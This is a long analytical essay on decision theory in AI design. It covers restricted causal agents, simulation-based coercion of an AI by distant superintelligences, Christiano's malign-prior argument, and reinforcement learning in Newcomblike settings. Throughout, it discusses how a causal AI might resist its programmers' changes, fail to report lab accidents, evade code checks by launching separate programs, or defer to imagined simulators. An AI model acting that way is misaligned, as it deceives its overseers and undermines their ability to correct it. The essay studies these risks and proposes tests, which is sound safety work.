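A designer who doubts that anyone will solve these problems in time could build an AI that uses CDT and keep it away from the situations where CDT fails. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this plan in his 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen. He thought the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, should carry out one limited task that would prevent an unaligned AGI built three months later from destroying the world. A CDT agent could plausibly do this if it thought only about things near in space, time and probability, wasn't superintelligent in every field, and couldn't freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, but didn't think anyone should attempt those with a first AGI.

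### What each limit is for

Yudkowsky listed these conditions without explaining them one by one, but CDT's known failures suggest a reason for each.

A bounded task gives other agents less to threaten. The share-trading AI gave in to Counterfactual Blackmail because it cared about its money. An AI that has to design a vaccine against one virus, and stop once the design passes a fixed set of tests, loses nothing in a market crash, so a blackmailer would have to threaten the vaccine project itself. The restriction has failed if the AI keeps working after the design has passed, asks for more computing power than the job needs, or offers deals to outsiders.

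Restricting the AI's thinking to what is near keeps it from dealing, even in imagination, with agents its designers can't check. Its thinking also needs a limit on probability, because a very unlikely outcome can outweigh the task in an expected-utility calculation. A one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit worth ten billion vaccines counts for as much as ten vaccines, so anyone who could make such an offer seem even barely possible could redirect the AI. A rule to ignore scenarios less likely than one in 100,000 would block the offer, but it could also hide a danger that the AI's model splits into many unlikely scenarios. If the vaccine could cause harm in 2,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in 200,000, the AI would ignore all of them even though the total risk would be about 1%. Designers can look for violations of these limits by deleting distant or very unlikely scenarios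 from the AI's model and seeing whether its plan changes.

An AI that isn't superintelligent in every field may be unable to model a rival well enough to give in to its demands. In the ultimatum game, a rival benefits from demanding nearly everything only if the CDT agent foresees the demand and complies. An AI that designs vaccines and has little understanding of other minds wouldn't foresee it. Unexpected skill at negotiating or at predicting other programs would be a warning sign. But ignorance doesn't protect the AI from Counterfactual Blackmail, where only the blackmailer has to make a prediction.

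The ban on free self-modification protects the other limits, because an AI that could finish its task sooner by thinking more widely has a reason to remove them. Comparing the running code with an approved copy would reveal an edit, but not a separate program that the AI had written and started elsewhere. The ban is also the designer's biggest sacrifice, because an AI that can't freely rewrite itself is hardly a seed AI. It could still propose changes, but it would improve only as fast as people could check them.

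### Simulators the AI only imagines

The limit on distance is partly a defence against agents that may not exist. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists several risks of an AI thinking in detail about alien civilisations. To predict a hostile superintelligence, the AI might run a working model of one, which could then escape the AI's control. It might give in to threats it imagined the superintelligence making. It could harm simulated aliens if it modelled them in enough detail to make them conscious. It might also believe that it was living in a simulation the aliens controlled.

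Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2016, explains how that belief could change the AI's behaviour. Suppose the AI has a goal that refers to the causes of what it observes, such as doing what the people typing its instructions want. A distant superintelligence that wants influence over the AI's part of the universe runs many simulations of AIs that can't tell themselves apart from this one. The AI works out that this is likely and concludes that it is probably simulated. It therefore expects that the "people" typing its instructions are probably whatever the simulator put there, so it tries to please the simulator.

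The AI's own model of the distant superintelligence causes the harm, without any signal passing between the two. If the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, it treats the AI's forecast of its behaviour as depending on what the superintelligence decides, so it has a reason to run the simulations. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, who intended it as a way for a friendly AI to manipulate an unfriendly one.

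CDT offers no protection here. Suppose the vaccine AI is sure that a million simulated copies of it exist and thinks it is equally likely to be any of them or the original. The probability s that it is simulated is then about 0.999999. It can submit a design that works or one that the simulators prefer. If it is real, only the working design succeeds, which is worth 1. If it is simulated, the simulators will make only their preferred design appear to succeed, which is also worth 1:

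CDT value of the working design = 1 − s = 0.000001

CDT value of the simulators' design = s = 0.999999

The AI submits the simulators' design even though CDT ignores non-causal links, because inside a simulation the simulators' response would be a causal effect of the AI's act.

A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) suggested that an agent using a more advanced decision theory might do better by refusing to be influenced, as it refuses to pay blackmailers. If simulators interfere only with AIs that would respond, a policy of not responding gives them no reason to interfere. The commenter thought that causal and evidential agents might be vulnerable where an agent using logical decision theory wasn't. Another commenter replied that any agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose a policy. If those beliefs are corrupted,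 the simulators' preferences would look to the agent like facts about the consequences of its actions, so it might never identify anyone to refuse.

The designer could also make some of the AI's controls independent of its beliefs. Arbital recommends a check that uses a direct input, such as a stop signal that takes effect whoever the AI thinks sent it. A commenter on the article argued that if the AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is simulated, people can correct them, provided that a few mistakes can't do serious harm. That condition is hard to meet, because every part of the system that makes predictions could go wrong at once. If the AI is 99.999% sure that it is simulated, it could make tens of thousands of mistakes. The commenter called that a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly predicted interference a hundred times should stop expecting it.

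Another participant replied that the belief might be true. If a distant superintelligence runs a million copies, most of the AIs that believe they are simulated are right, so a method that removes only false beliefs won't help.

Arbital advises designers to make a first AI that doesn't think about aliens, since no known task for a limited AI requires it. It also concedes that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally consider them, for example when asking why we see no sign of other civilisations. One commenter thought it was futile to keep sophisticated systems from ideas that humans could come up with, but expected straightforward strategies to prevent the problem. He also warned that if researchers raise concerns this strange, people may ignore their more serious ones. A reply said the worry is about an AI with great intellectual power whose preferences make it use only a fraction of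 that power. If such an AI modelled a smaller mind without those limits, the smaller mind could be more dangerous. A restricted CDT system could easily be an AI of this kind.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor could be open to this kind of influence because of the prior it starts with. His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which considers every program that could have produced the predictor's observations. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

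1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in a few of them.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, and infer that predictors elsewhere give their universe some weight.
3. They guess which features of their universe the program outputs, and arrange those features to match what a predictor is observing.
4. Their program predicts well, so the predictor comes to rely on it.
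5. When someone uses the predictor to make an important decision, the inhabitants change the output to get the decision they want.

The plan to deceive adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants think of it themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe with such inhabitants. A program that matches all the data the predictor has at the time of an important decision would need at least a million bytes, so the description of the inhabitants' universe would be a small part of the total.

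They also have an advantage over an honest program because they need to predict well only where it gains them influence. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors theirs, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight by between 10⁹ and 10¹², which offsets 30 to 40 bits of extra program length. These figures are all rough guesses, and a change of a few dozen bits either way could reverse the result.

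*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants can't know how their universe produces output. In one example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That allows 3⁸⁰ combinations, and the inhabitants can't work out the correct one from anything they observe. The paper also argues that deceiving the predictor would be suicidal, because the predictor stops running a program whose predictions fail. Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know the right combination, because they could write the same message in many places at once, such as in the highest-energy events in their universe. He also thought a program was much less likely to pick out one camera on one planet, as an honest program must, than to pick out something a whole civilisation was trying to make conspicuous.

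In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubts that the inhabitants could understand the predictor well enough. They live inside one of the programs it considers, so they would have to anticipate its results with far less computing power than it has. A reply to nostalgebraist pointed out that methods of solving the same problem often vary enormously in efficiency, so the inhabitants might find one that needs less computing power.

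Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because he thought the universal prior simply followed the evidence. He now thinks the prior contains a mistake that simulators might exploit. Nothing in the prior specifies that the predictor is a machine inside the universe it is studying, so extra bits are needed to specify that its observations come from a robot's sensors rather than from the middle of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers need fewer of those bits. But for the exploit to work, their universe must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations that a real machine could run.

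An AI could have the same problem without the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi imagines people asking a superintelligent predictor whether fighting a hostile alien neighbour or giving up territory would make them happier in ten years. They would almost certainly win the war, but the predictor reasons that simulations of such a moment take little compute, so it is probably in one, and that the most likely simulators favour the aliens. It therefore forecasts that the people will be happier if they give up territory.

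Matolcsi's remedy is to weight each possibility by how much depends on the decision. Suppose the predictor is 99.9% sure that it is simulated, but 10,000 times as much depends on its answer if it is real. The real case then gets a weight of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the simulated case gets 0.999 × 1, or about 1, so the predictor should answer as if it were real. This remedy is harder to apply to a bounded task. An AI that cares only whether its vaccine design passes the tests has as much at stake in a simulated laboratory as in a real one, unless its designers can define the task so that only real tests count. Matolcsi thinks this probably won't matter in the near future, and that ordinary difficulties with building truthful predictors will come first.

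### Understanding one theory beyond the one in use

Yudkowsky argued that people should understand logical decision theories before building a restricted CDT system, because those theories show which kinds of thinking to restrict. For example, a designer who had studied only CDT would have little reason to stop an AI from thinking about simulators.

He compared this with programming, where if you write the most sophisticated program you can, you won't be clever enough to debug it. Mergesort and quicksort both sort lists, and he treated mergesort as the simpler one. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would trust her much less if she used mergesort because it was the best method she could understand, since she wouldn't know what she was giving up.

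This is a good argument for knowing how CDT fails and what the alternatives would do. But quicksort is a finished method, whereas nobody yet knows how to calculate logical counterfactuals in general. If designers had to wait for a complete theory, restricting CDT would save them little time. In a later online discussion, one participant agreed that people need to understand the basic points of decision theory to forecast what AIs will do, but saw no need to develop a more advanced theory. Another replied that intelligent people still disagree about those basic points and that nobody has stated them formally. Designers can already use much of what researchers have learned, such as the fact that a CDT agent pays retro-blackmailers, but they can't be sure that the known failures are the only ones.

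### Cohen's case for a causal agent that gets there first

Cohen thought this caution about decision theory was mostly unnecessary. He gave a probability above 99% that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would secure humanity's future, and wanted researchers to work on other problems, such as how to specify goals about the outside world. He argued that an unrestricted agent that came first would gain a decisive advantage and make sure that nobody built anything able to challenge it. He would count a limited AI as a success only if it also prevented challengers, and he thought that once designers knew how to achieve that, a better decision theory would add nothing.

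This argument would answer Yudkowsky's worry about a later LDT rival, because there wouldn't be one. But much of its conclusion is assumed in its definition of success. The designer needs to know whether a CDT agent can reach a position where nobody can challenge it, and it might have to bargain with governments, other developers and their AIs first. Someone who stole its original code in the first week could blackmail it without building a rival superintelligence.

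The agent would also have to keep its position. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This makes lasting control more plausible, but the claim is only that it is feasible, not that it is likely. Cohen's agent would have to win those powers' support or do without it. Controlling the Earth also wouldn't protect the agent from its own beliefs about distant simulators.

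Yudkowsky's plan also depends on doubtful assumptions. It needs a task that is small enough for a restricted system but large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. To carry out such a task, the system might have to predict how rival developers, and perhaps their AIs, would respond, which is the kind of thinking its designers want to limit. If the task only delayed other developers, somebody would still have to solve the original problem before the delay ended.

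A designer can't simply combine the two plans for extra safety, because Cohen's agent protects itself by becoming powerful enough to prevent any challenge, while Yudkowsky's is safe only if it never becomes that kind of agent.

### The programmers and the copies

A system that met all of Yudkowsky's conditions would still have predictors nearby, such as the programmers in Soares and Fallenstein's example, whose forecasts are 90% accurate. Suppose the vaccine AI wants to use a laboratory, and using it is worth 10 to the AI. The programmers will agree only if they expect the AI to report any accident afterwards, and a small accident is certain. Reporting it will delay the project, a delay the AI values at -2.

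An AI that would report accidents gets the laboratory 90% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2. One that wouldn't report them gets it 10% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Once a CDT agent has the laboratory, reporting would only lower its payoff by 2, so it doesn't report. The programmers usually foresee this and refuse it access. They could install sensors that report accidents automatically, make later access depend on honest reports, or give the AI a preference for reporting. Each of these solves the problem for accidents in the laboratory, but the programmers would still need to find a solution for every other promise they wanted the AI to keep.

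Copies of the AI can also end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two copies that each design half of the vaccine on a shared computer might both reserve extra memory and slow each other down, unless they share the goal of finishing the whole vaccine.

In some arrangements, the designers might prefer that copies of the AI not cooperate with each other. Suppose they reward each copy for reporting the other's mistakes, although both copies would be better off if neither reported. CDT copies that can't communicate would both report, while copies using a logical decision theory could both stay silent. CDT would therefore help the designers, provided the copies couldn't make a binding agreement beforehand.

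## Leaving the choice of decision theory to the AI

A designer who can't finish a decision theory in time, and doesn't want to restrict the system, could leave the question to the AI. Eli Tyre raised this possibility on LessWrong when he asked why the early Singularity Institute had treated decision theory as a problem to solve first. Wei Dai had recently said that the worry was roughly that an AI built without a complete decision theory might give in to threats from agents it could only reason about, lose a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs. This reason surprised Tyre, because the institute expected most parts of a seed AI to start out flawed and the AI to examine each part and replace it with a better one. Human researchers had found the faults in CDT by thinking about it, and Tyre asked why an early seed AI wouldn't do the same and then change its decision theory.

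Which theory the AI ends up with depends on how it judges replacements. A CDT agent that compares candidates by their causal effects will install Son-of-CDT, which still pays anyone who holds the agent's original code. An AI that reasons about decision theory the way a philosopher does could question CDT's way of comparing candidates, and so reject the replacement CDT recommends. An AI could also be built to find the theory its makers would have chosen after long thought. Its current theory doesn't settle which one that is, because the question is about people.

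Greater intelligence doesn't make a CDT agent reconsider its decision theory as a philosopher might. In Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent can work out that AIs which make themselves refuse to pay lose nothing, while AIs like itself lose $100 million. But it chooses acts by their causal effects, and by that measure making itself refuse still looks like a mistake. In 2018, Yudkowsky made the general point that decision theory has several fixed points, meaning theories that an agent using them won't abandon. As with preferences, he said, a self-improving AI won't necessarily arrive at the one its designers want.

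### Asking what people would have wanted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an indirect approach, in which designers specify how to find a standard instead of specifying the standard itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using this approach for decision theory if the problem proves too hard to solve directly. The AI would discover a satisfactory theory by working out what humans would have wanted if they had had more time. It wouldn't rely on its own judgement of which theory is best, so it wouldn't necessarily approve a bad theory that it started with.

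They reply that the designers must first trust the system to make that one decision well, and doubt that anyone understands decision theory well enough even for this. The AI would have to act before it had the answer. It would use some temporary theory to choose which people to study, how long to think and how to respond to any blackmailer in the meantime.

A temporary decision theory can interfere with the search for its successor. Suppose a CDT agent is sure that a retro-blackmailer is about to release her virus whatever it does now. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that people, after long thought, would want it to refuse her. If it learned this, it would refuse and lose $150 million instead of paying her $100 million, so it expects the search to cost it 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million. It would pay up to that amount to delay the search until the blackmailer had gone. Using EDT in the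 meantime could interfere in a different way, since EDT agents sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which the search is meant to gather.

The designer could give the AI a strong preference for completing the search, but she would have to define completion. Otherwise the AI might count an hour's consultation with one philosopher as a complete search. She could also forbid the AI to make permanent commitments or change its own code until the search ends. This would protect the eventual answer but leave the AI with its temporary theory's weaknesses for longer.

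The question put to the AI may also have no single answer. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for over 50 years, so what "humans with more time" would conclude could depend on which humans the AI models and which arguments they hear first. A tester could check this by running the search several times, varying the people and the order of the arguments. If the answers differ, they reflect the set-up as much as what people would want on reflection.

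Soares and Fallenstein add that a designer who settles for CDT as the temporary theory still has to complete it by specifying where the agent's act belongs in the causal graph, which policies are available, and what counts as an observation. Decision theorists would still have work to do under the indirect approach, but it would be different work.

### Whether an AI can do philosophy for its makers

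In 2012 Yudkowsky objected to any plan for having an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that the AI's makers can't answer themselves. He thought this was possible in principle but improbable and very unreliable. In his view, philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer, whereas some other problems are hard because a well-specified calculation is too long for a human mind. He thought anyone who had the procedure for a philosophical problem could probably get the answer with little computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

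A designer who receives a new decision theory from an AI has no conclusive way to check it. If a program she didn't understand factorised a huge number, she could multiply the factors together to check the result. She can test a decision theory on the gum case, the two-box sale and the various kinds of blackmail, and reject it if it fails. But a theory that passes might still have the kind of fault she hoped the AI would find, one that nobody has thought of.

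Dai took almost the opposite position in 2019. He thought it potentially dangerous to put superhuman computation into anything except philosophy, because any decision theory that people devise might contain a flaw that other agents could exploit, or might make an AI slow to commit or bad at negotiating. He therefore wanted the computation used to find and fix such flaws before it was used to act on any particular theory, at least until the superhuman philosophy gave a reason to do otherwise. In a later reply to Tyre, he said he wasn't sure why the institute hadn't adopted something closer to this view. Ideally, he thought, a seed AI would solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy.

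One argument for his position is that humans plausibly have a way of doing philosophy that corrects itself, though they don't seem to use a decision theory that would correct itself until it became the right one. The evidence is that people who began with no explicit theory went on to find faults in EDT, CDT and UDT. If so, a designer should try to give the AI that philosophical ability instead of a finished theory. She could have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without understanding how they do philosophy. Or she could work out what philosophy is, precisely enough to write it as an algorithm. The study of that question is called metaphilosophy.

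Writing the algorithm would answer Yudkowsky's objection, but it requires the knowledge he said was missing. The black box doesn't, because a designer can specify "whatever these philosophers would conclude" without knowing what that is. She then has the same reasons to trust the AI's answer as to trust the philosophers. The AI may also repeat their mistakes faster than anyone can notice them.

Dai himself regards bad philosophy as a serious risk. He worries less about an AI choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT than about it making a subtler error, such as simulating another agent for too long before settling its own position. This gives the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals that favour itself. The UDT agent that foresaw its human opponent writing 9, and so settled for $1, made this kind of mistake. An AI could do the same while it was still working on decision theory, and be bound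 to a bad deal before it understood the error.

Estimates of how soon an AI could do this work reliably are rough. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly, but it doesn't say when. The main obstacle it identifies is that philosophical answers generally can't be verified. This obstacle also bears on whether AIs will inevitably be worse at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science, where answers are easier to check, a question Dai discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai judges from the slow progress of comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, that solving metaphilosophy may take several decades or more. A designer could accept both estimates and still be unable to tell whether her AI was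 good enough.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same theory

The designer's choice of starting theory would matter less if all sufficiently intelligent agents ended up with the same one. One participant in the discussion of Tyre's question doubted that they would, and thought decision theories were probably more like values than empirical beliefs. Two agents that disagree about the mass of the Moon will agree after enough measurements, but a CDT agent and an EDT agent rewrite themselves into different successors.

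A critic called this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence didn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The first participant answered that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with copies, but that their successors would still behave differently from those of EDT agents. Somebody pointed out that a CDT agent will arrange to cooperate only with copies that its commitment can causally affect, so it won't arrange to trade with a twin too far away for any signal to reach.

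The critic accepted that agreement wouldn't be complete, and compared this to probability theory, where agents with different priors come to agree only under certain conditions. For example, an agent that starts by giving a possibility zero probability will never come to believe in it. The critic expected decision theories to fall into similar classes, and thought that every mind anyone actually builds would probably be in the same class, but wasn't confident and said the question hadn't been studied.

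The comparison helps explain why experience doesn't correct a CDT agent. After finding box B empty in a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem, the agent will still take both boxes, because CDT favours that however likely box B is to be full. Like an agent with a prior of zero, it has ruled out the relevant possibility in advance, but through how it compares acts rather than through its beliefs.

This supports the first participant's view of agents that use their current rule to revise themselves. It is weaker evidence about agents that can question their rule, which are the ones that would have to converge for Dai's plan to work. Human philosophers can question their rules and haven't agreed, but they are few, think slowly and have worked on the problem for only a few decades.

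The critic also thought that values were a poor example of something that never converges. A mind probably stores only a partial version of its values, and needs a lot of reasoning to turn that into a complete ranking of outcomes. That reasoning draws on its decision theory and its standards of evidence, so minds that agreed on those would also agree somewhat on values.

### Deferring to people when theories disagree

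If decision theories behave like values, a designer might treat them as some researchers propose to treat values, by building an AI that helps people correct it. The participant who drew the comparison suggested that an AI could try to avoid acts that rely on decision theories humans might reject on reflection, and could help people work out their own views about decision theory. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach was more or less promising for decision theory than for values.

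The proposal works well for an AI that resists repair. A CDT agent that pays $49 million to stop its programmers from changing it does so because of how CDT treats the agent's own copy, and many people would reject that treatment. Under the proposed rule, the agent would let the programmers change it. The rule also gives a clear answer in Evidential Blackmail, where the only argument for paying is the kind of evidential reasoning that leads to trouble elsewhere.

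Newcomb's problem is harder, because taking one box relies on a theory that causalists reject and taking both relies on one that evidentialists reject. The AI has to do one or the other, so it needs a default or permission to ask its overseers. If it asks, a predictor will forecast what the overseers will say. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher gains $100 million if the victim pays and loses $150 million otherwise. If she cared only about her average winnings, she would release the virus whenever she thought the overseers were more than 60% likely to pay. An AI that deferred to frightened overseers would attract her threat, however well it reasoned. The overseers could reduce this danger by settling their answers to the standard threats before anybody makes one.

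A tester could give the AI choices on which the theories disagree, leave out any mention of predictors or philosophy, and see whether it recognises that it should ask. An AI that asks only when a problem resembles a textbook example won't defer in situations its designers didn't foresee.

### Research meant to remove confusion

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that decision theory is worth studying even if nobody builds the result into an AI. The strange and inconsistent recommendations of CDT and EDT suggested to him that people misunderstand something basic about decision-making, and he expected that removing the confusion would clarify how optimisation works in general. He said the main worry was never that people would make AI insufficiently "decision-theoretic" or mistakenly build CDT into it, and he didn't want decision theorists to try to build AI systems, even imaginary ones. He thought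 it was fine for an AI's sound reasoning to arise incidentally, provided that it did arise, the system was safe and reliable, and the properties that made it so weren't hidden from its designers.

Another participant gave a similar explanation of the early work. The institute's researchers, the participant said, wanted to describe an agent that is part of its environment and remains stable when it reflects on itself, and decision theory was part of both subjects. These explanations differ from Dai's account of the original worry, so people close to the research don't fully agree about why it began.

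If Bensinger is right, Tyre's question doesn't undermine the research, because a designer who leaves the choice to an AI still needs to understand enough to recognise a bad answer, or to notice that the AI is treating a contested assumption as obvious. Bensinger's reason is less helpful for deciding when to stop the research. The critic in the convergence dispute thought it would have been worth investing quite a lot in the subject 15 years earlier, in case the problem was easy. But the critic noted that it hadn't turned out to be easy, and no longer expected more thought to produce a quick breakthrough.

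### Acting on several theories at once

An AI that is still looking for the right theory could divide its confidence among several candidates and weigh how much is at stake according to each. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent who does this should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

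Their example replaces Newcomb's money with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. Each dose saves one life. With a 99% accurate predictor, the EDT values are:

Only box B: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

Both boxes: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives

EDT therefore favours taking one box by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours taking both by one life. Suppose the agent has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, and multiplies each difference by her credence in that theory. Taking one box scores 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 and taking both scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, so she takes both.

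Now suppose that other agents elsewhere face the same problem and tend to reason as she does. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they do too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. The stakes rise under EDT. They stay the same under CDT, because her choice has no effect on the others. If there are N such agents, and her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by d, EDT's difference becomes 8.8 × (1 + N × d):

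| Correlated agents | Weight for one box | Weight for both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.90 | Both |
| 3 agents, each 1 percentage point likelier to take one box | 0.906 | 0.90 | One |
| 1 exact copy | 1.76 | 0.90 | One |
| 1,000 agents, each 1 percentage point likelier to take one box | 9.68 | 0.90 | One |

MacAskill and colleagues show that even a 1% credence in EDT can be decisive. For that to happen, the stakes under EDT have to grow by a factor of 11.25. This takes about 1,025 other agents, each of whom is one percentage point more likely to choose an option if the decision-maker chooses it. They think this number is small compared with the number of people who could live in the future, which one estimate puts at 10¹⁶ for the Earth alone. An AI running on many machines might find such agents among its own copies.

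Their case for weighing stakes at all begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which box A holds $980,000 and box B may hold $1 million. Under EDT, taking only box B and taking both boxes are equally good, at $990,000 each, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Even someone 90% confident in EDT therefore has nothing to lose by following CDT here. They also imagine a decision with ten lives at stake, and a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. Under either theory, the book isn't worth buying, because the theory already recommends an act. But it seems reckless for someone who is unsure between the theories to refuse to pay $5.

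The same method can lead an AI into EDT's mistakes. In Evidential Blackmail, paying is better by $50 million under EDT, and refusing is better by $100 million under CDT. An AI with a 10% credence in EDT gives paying a weight of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and refusing a weight of 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it refuses. But suppose it has 18 exact copies that have each received such a message, and it cares equally about all their losses. The weight for paying becomes 5 × 19 = 95, while the weight for refusing stays at 90, so it pays. All 19 programs then lose $100 million each, although the AI was 90% confident in CDT, which recommends refusing. A tester could look for this by changing only the number of copies the AI believes it has and seeing whether its choice changes.

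MacAskill and colleagues admit that the case for weighing stakes faces a regress. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty. She might give some credence to a rival rule, to follow whichever theory she considers most likely and ignore the stakes. To combine this rule with hedging, she needs a third-level rule, and so on. Philosophers can leave the regress open, but a program needs a top-level rule, which its designer must write. An AI that hedges between theories therefore still starts with a decision theory that its designer chose.

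It is also unclear what kind of "ought" is involved. In ethics, one can distinguish what people morally ought to do, according to the correct moral theory, from what it is rational for them to do when they are unsure which theory is correct. Decision theories are already theories of what is rational, so the same distinction can't be drawn for them. This matters less to a designer, who mainly wants to know what each rule would make the AI do.

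To compare the stakes on a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues give each outcome the same value under both theories, since the theories differ only in the probabilities they use. They show that this doesn't always favour EDT by giving the agent an evil twin. The agent can take $10,000 for charity from box A, and box B may hold another $20,000. Her twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that cancels out hers dollar for dollar. The twin makes no difference under CDT, which favours taking both boxes by $10,000. Under EDT, he halves the advantage of taking only box B from $9,600 to $4,800. Someone with a 60% credence in EDT would then give a weight of 2,880 to taking only box B and 4,000 to taking both, and so would take both, as CDT recommends.

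Other agents could also be anticorrelated with her, tending to take both boxes when she takes one. If they exactly balanced the agents who choose as she does, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would determine her choice. MacAskill and colleagues think such a balance would be a striking coincidence. If the anticorrelated agents were more numerous, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes.

An infinite universe would contain infinitely many agents like her, and the total number of lives saved would be infinite whatever she did. To compare her options, MacAskill and colleagues consider larger and larger regions around her and rank one act above another if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. The stakes under EDT grow without limit as the region grows, so any credence in EDT above zero eventually outweighs CDT. But under this rule, the ranking of two acts can change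 if the same people, with the same welfare, simply live in different places. Many philosophers find that unacceptable, and the known ways to avoid it leave many pairs of infinite worlds impossible to compare.

A designer may be uneasy about an AI whose every choice could depend on a one-in-a-million credence. One online critic of the argument proposed giving EDT no credence, because it clearly gives the wrong answer in Evidential Blackmail. Another participant replied that such a strict standard might leave no decision theory with any credence. Excluding EDT also wouldn't remove the problem, because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, their argument works equally well for functional decision theory. An agent following that theory also takes the choices of similar agents into account, but refuses to pay the blackmailer.

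## How trained systems acquire a decision theory and how it is tested

Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing a decision theory into them. A program adjusts the billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, and the finished network contains no written-out rule for comparing acts. A language model, the kind of system behind most AI assistants, first learns to predict text, including whatever people have written about Newcomb's problem. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to produce outputs that earn high reward. A developer can still influence how the system chooses through the situations she trains it in, the behaviour she rewards and the written instructions she gives it. If she used such a system as a seed AI, these would be its starting conditions, and she would have to find out afterwards which decision theory they had produced.

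### Rewards that depend on how the learner usually acts

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a self-driving car whose maker has it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents. Once many such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut them off. Journeys then take longer, and careful driving prevents fewer accidents than the experiment suggested.

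In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next situation depend on the present situation and the learner's action. Bell and colleagues study what they call Newcomblike decision processes, in which the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the learner's policy, including the probability that it takes each action. Their learners keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. The learners increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate but still try the others occasionally.

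Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's odds but can't foresee its individual choices. If the learner takes one box with probability p, she fills the opaque box with probability p:

Average from taking one box = 10p

Average from taking both = 5 + 10p

Average from the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

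| Chance of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both | Average from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But when a learner that nearly always takes one box occasionally tries both, it gets almost 15. It therefore starts taking both more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner's estimated payoffs for the two choices fall, but taking both still earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner keeps shifting toward taking both until it almost always does so and earns about 5.

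Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it comes to choose the acts with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if it uses only acts that are best given the policy itself. Some causalists propose ratifiability as a repair for CDT, but here ordinary training produces it without anyone specifying it. A learner that stopped exploring early enough could keep taking one box, because it would never discover that taking both pays more.

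A learner can also settle on the worse of two ratifiable policies. Suppose its opponent chooses A with the same probability as the learner does, and each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, since switching to A against an opponent who plays B earns nothing. A learner that reaches this policy can keep getting 1, although it would get 2 by always choosing A.

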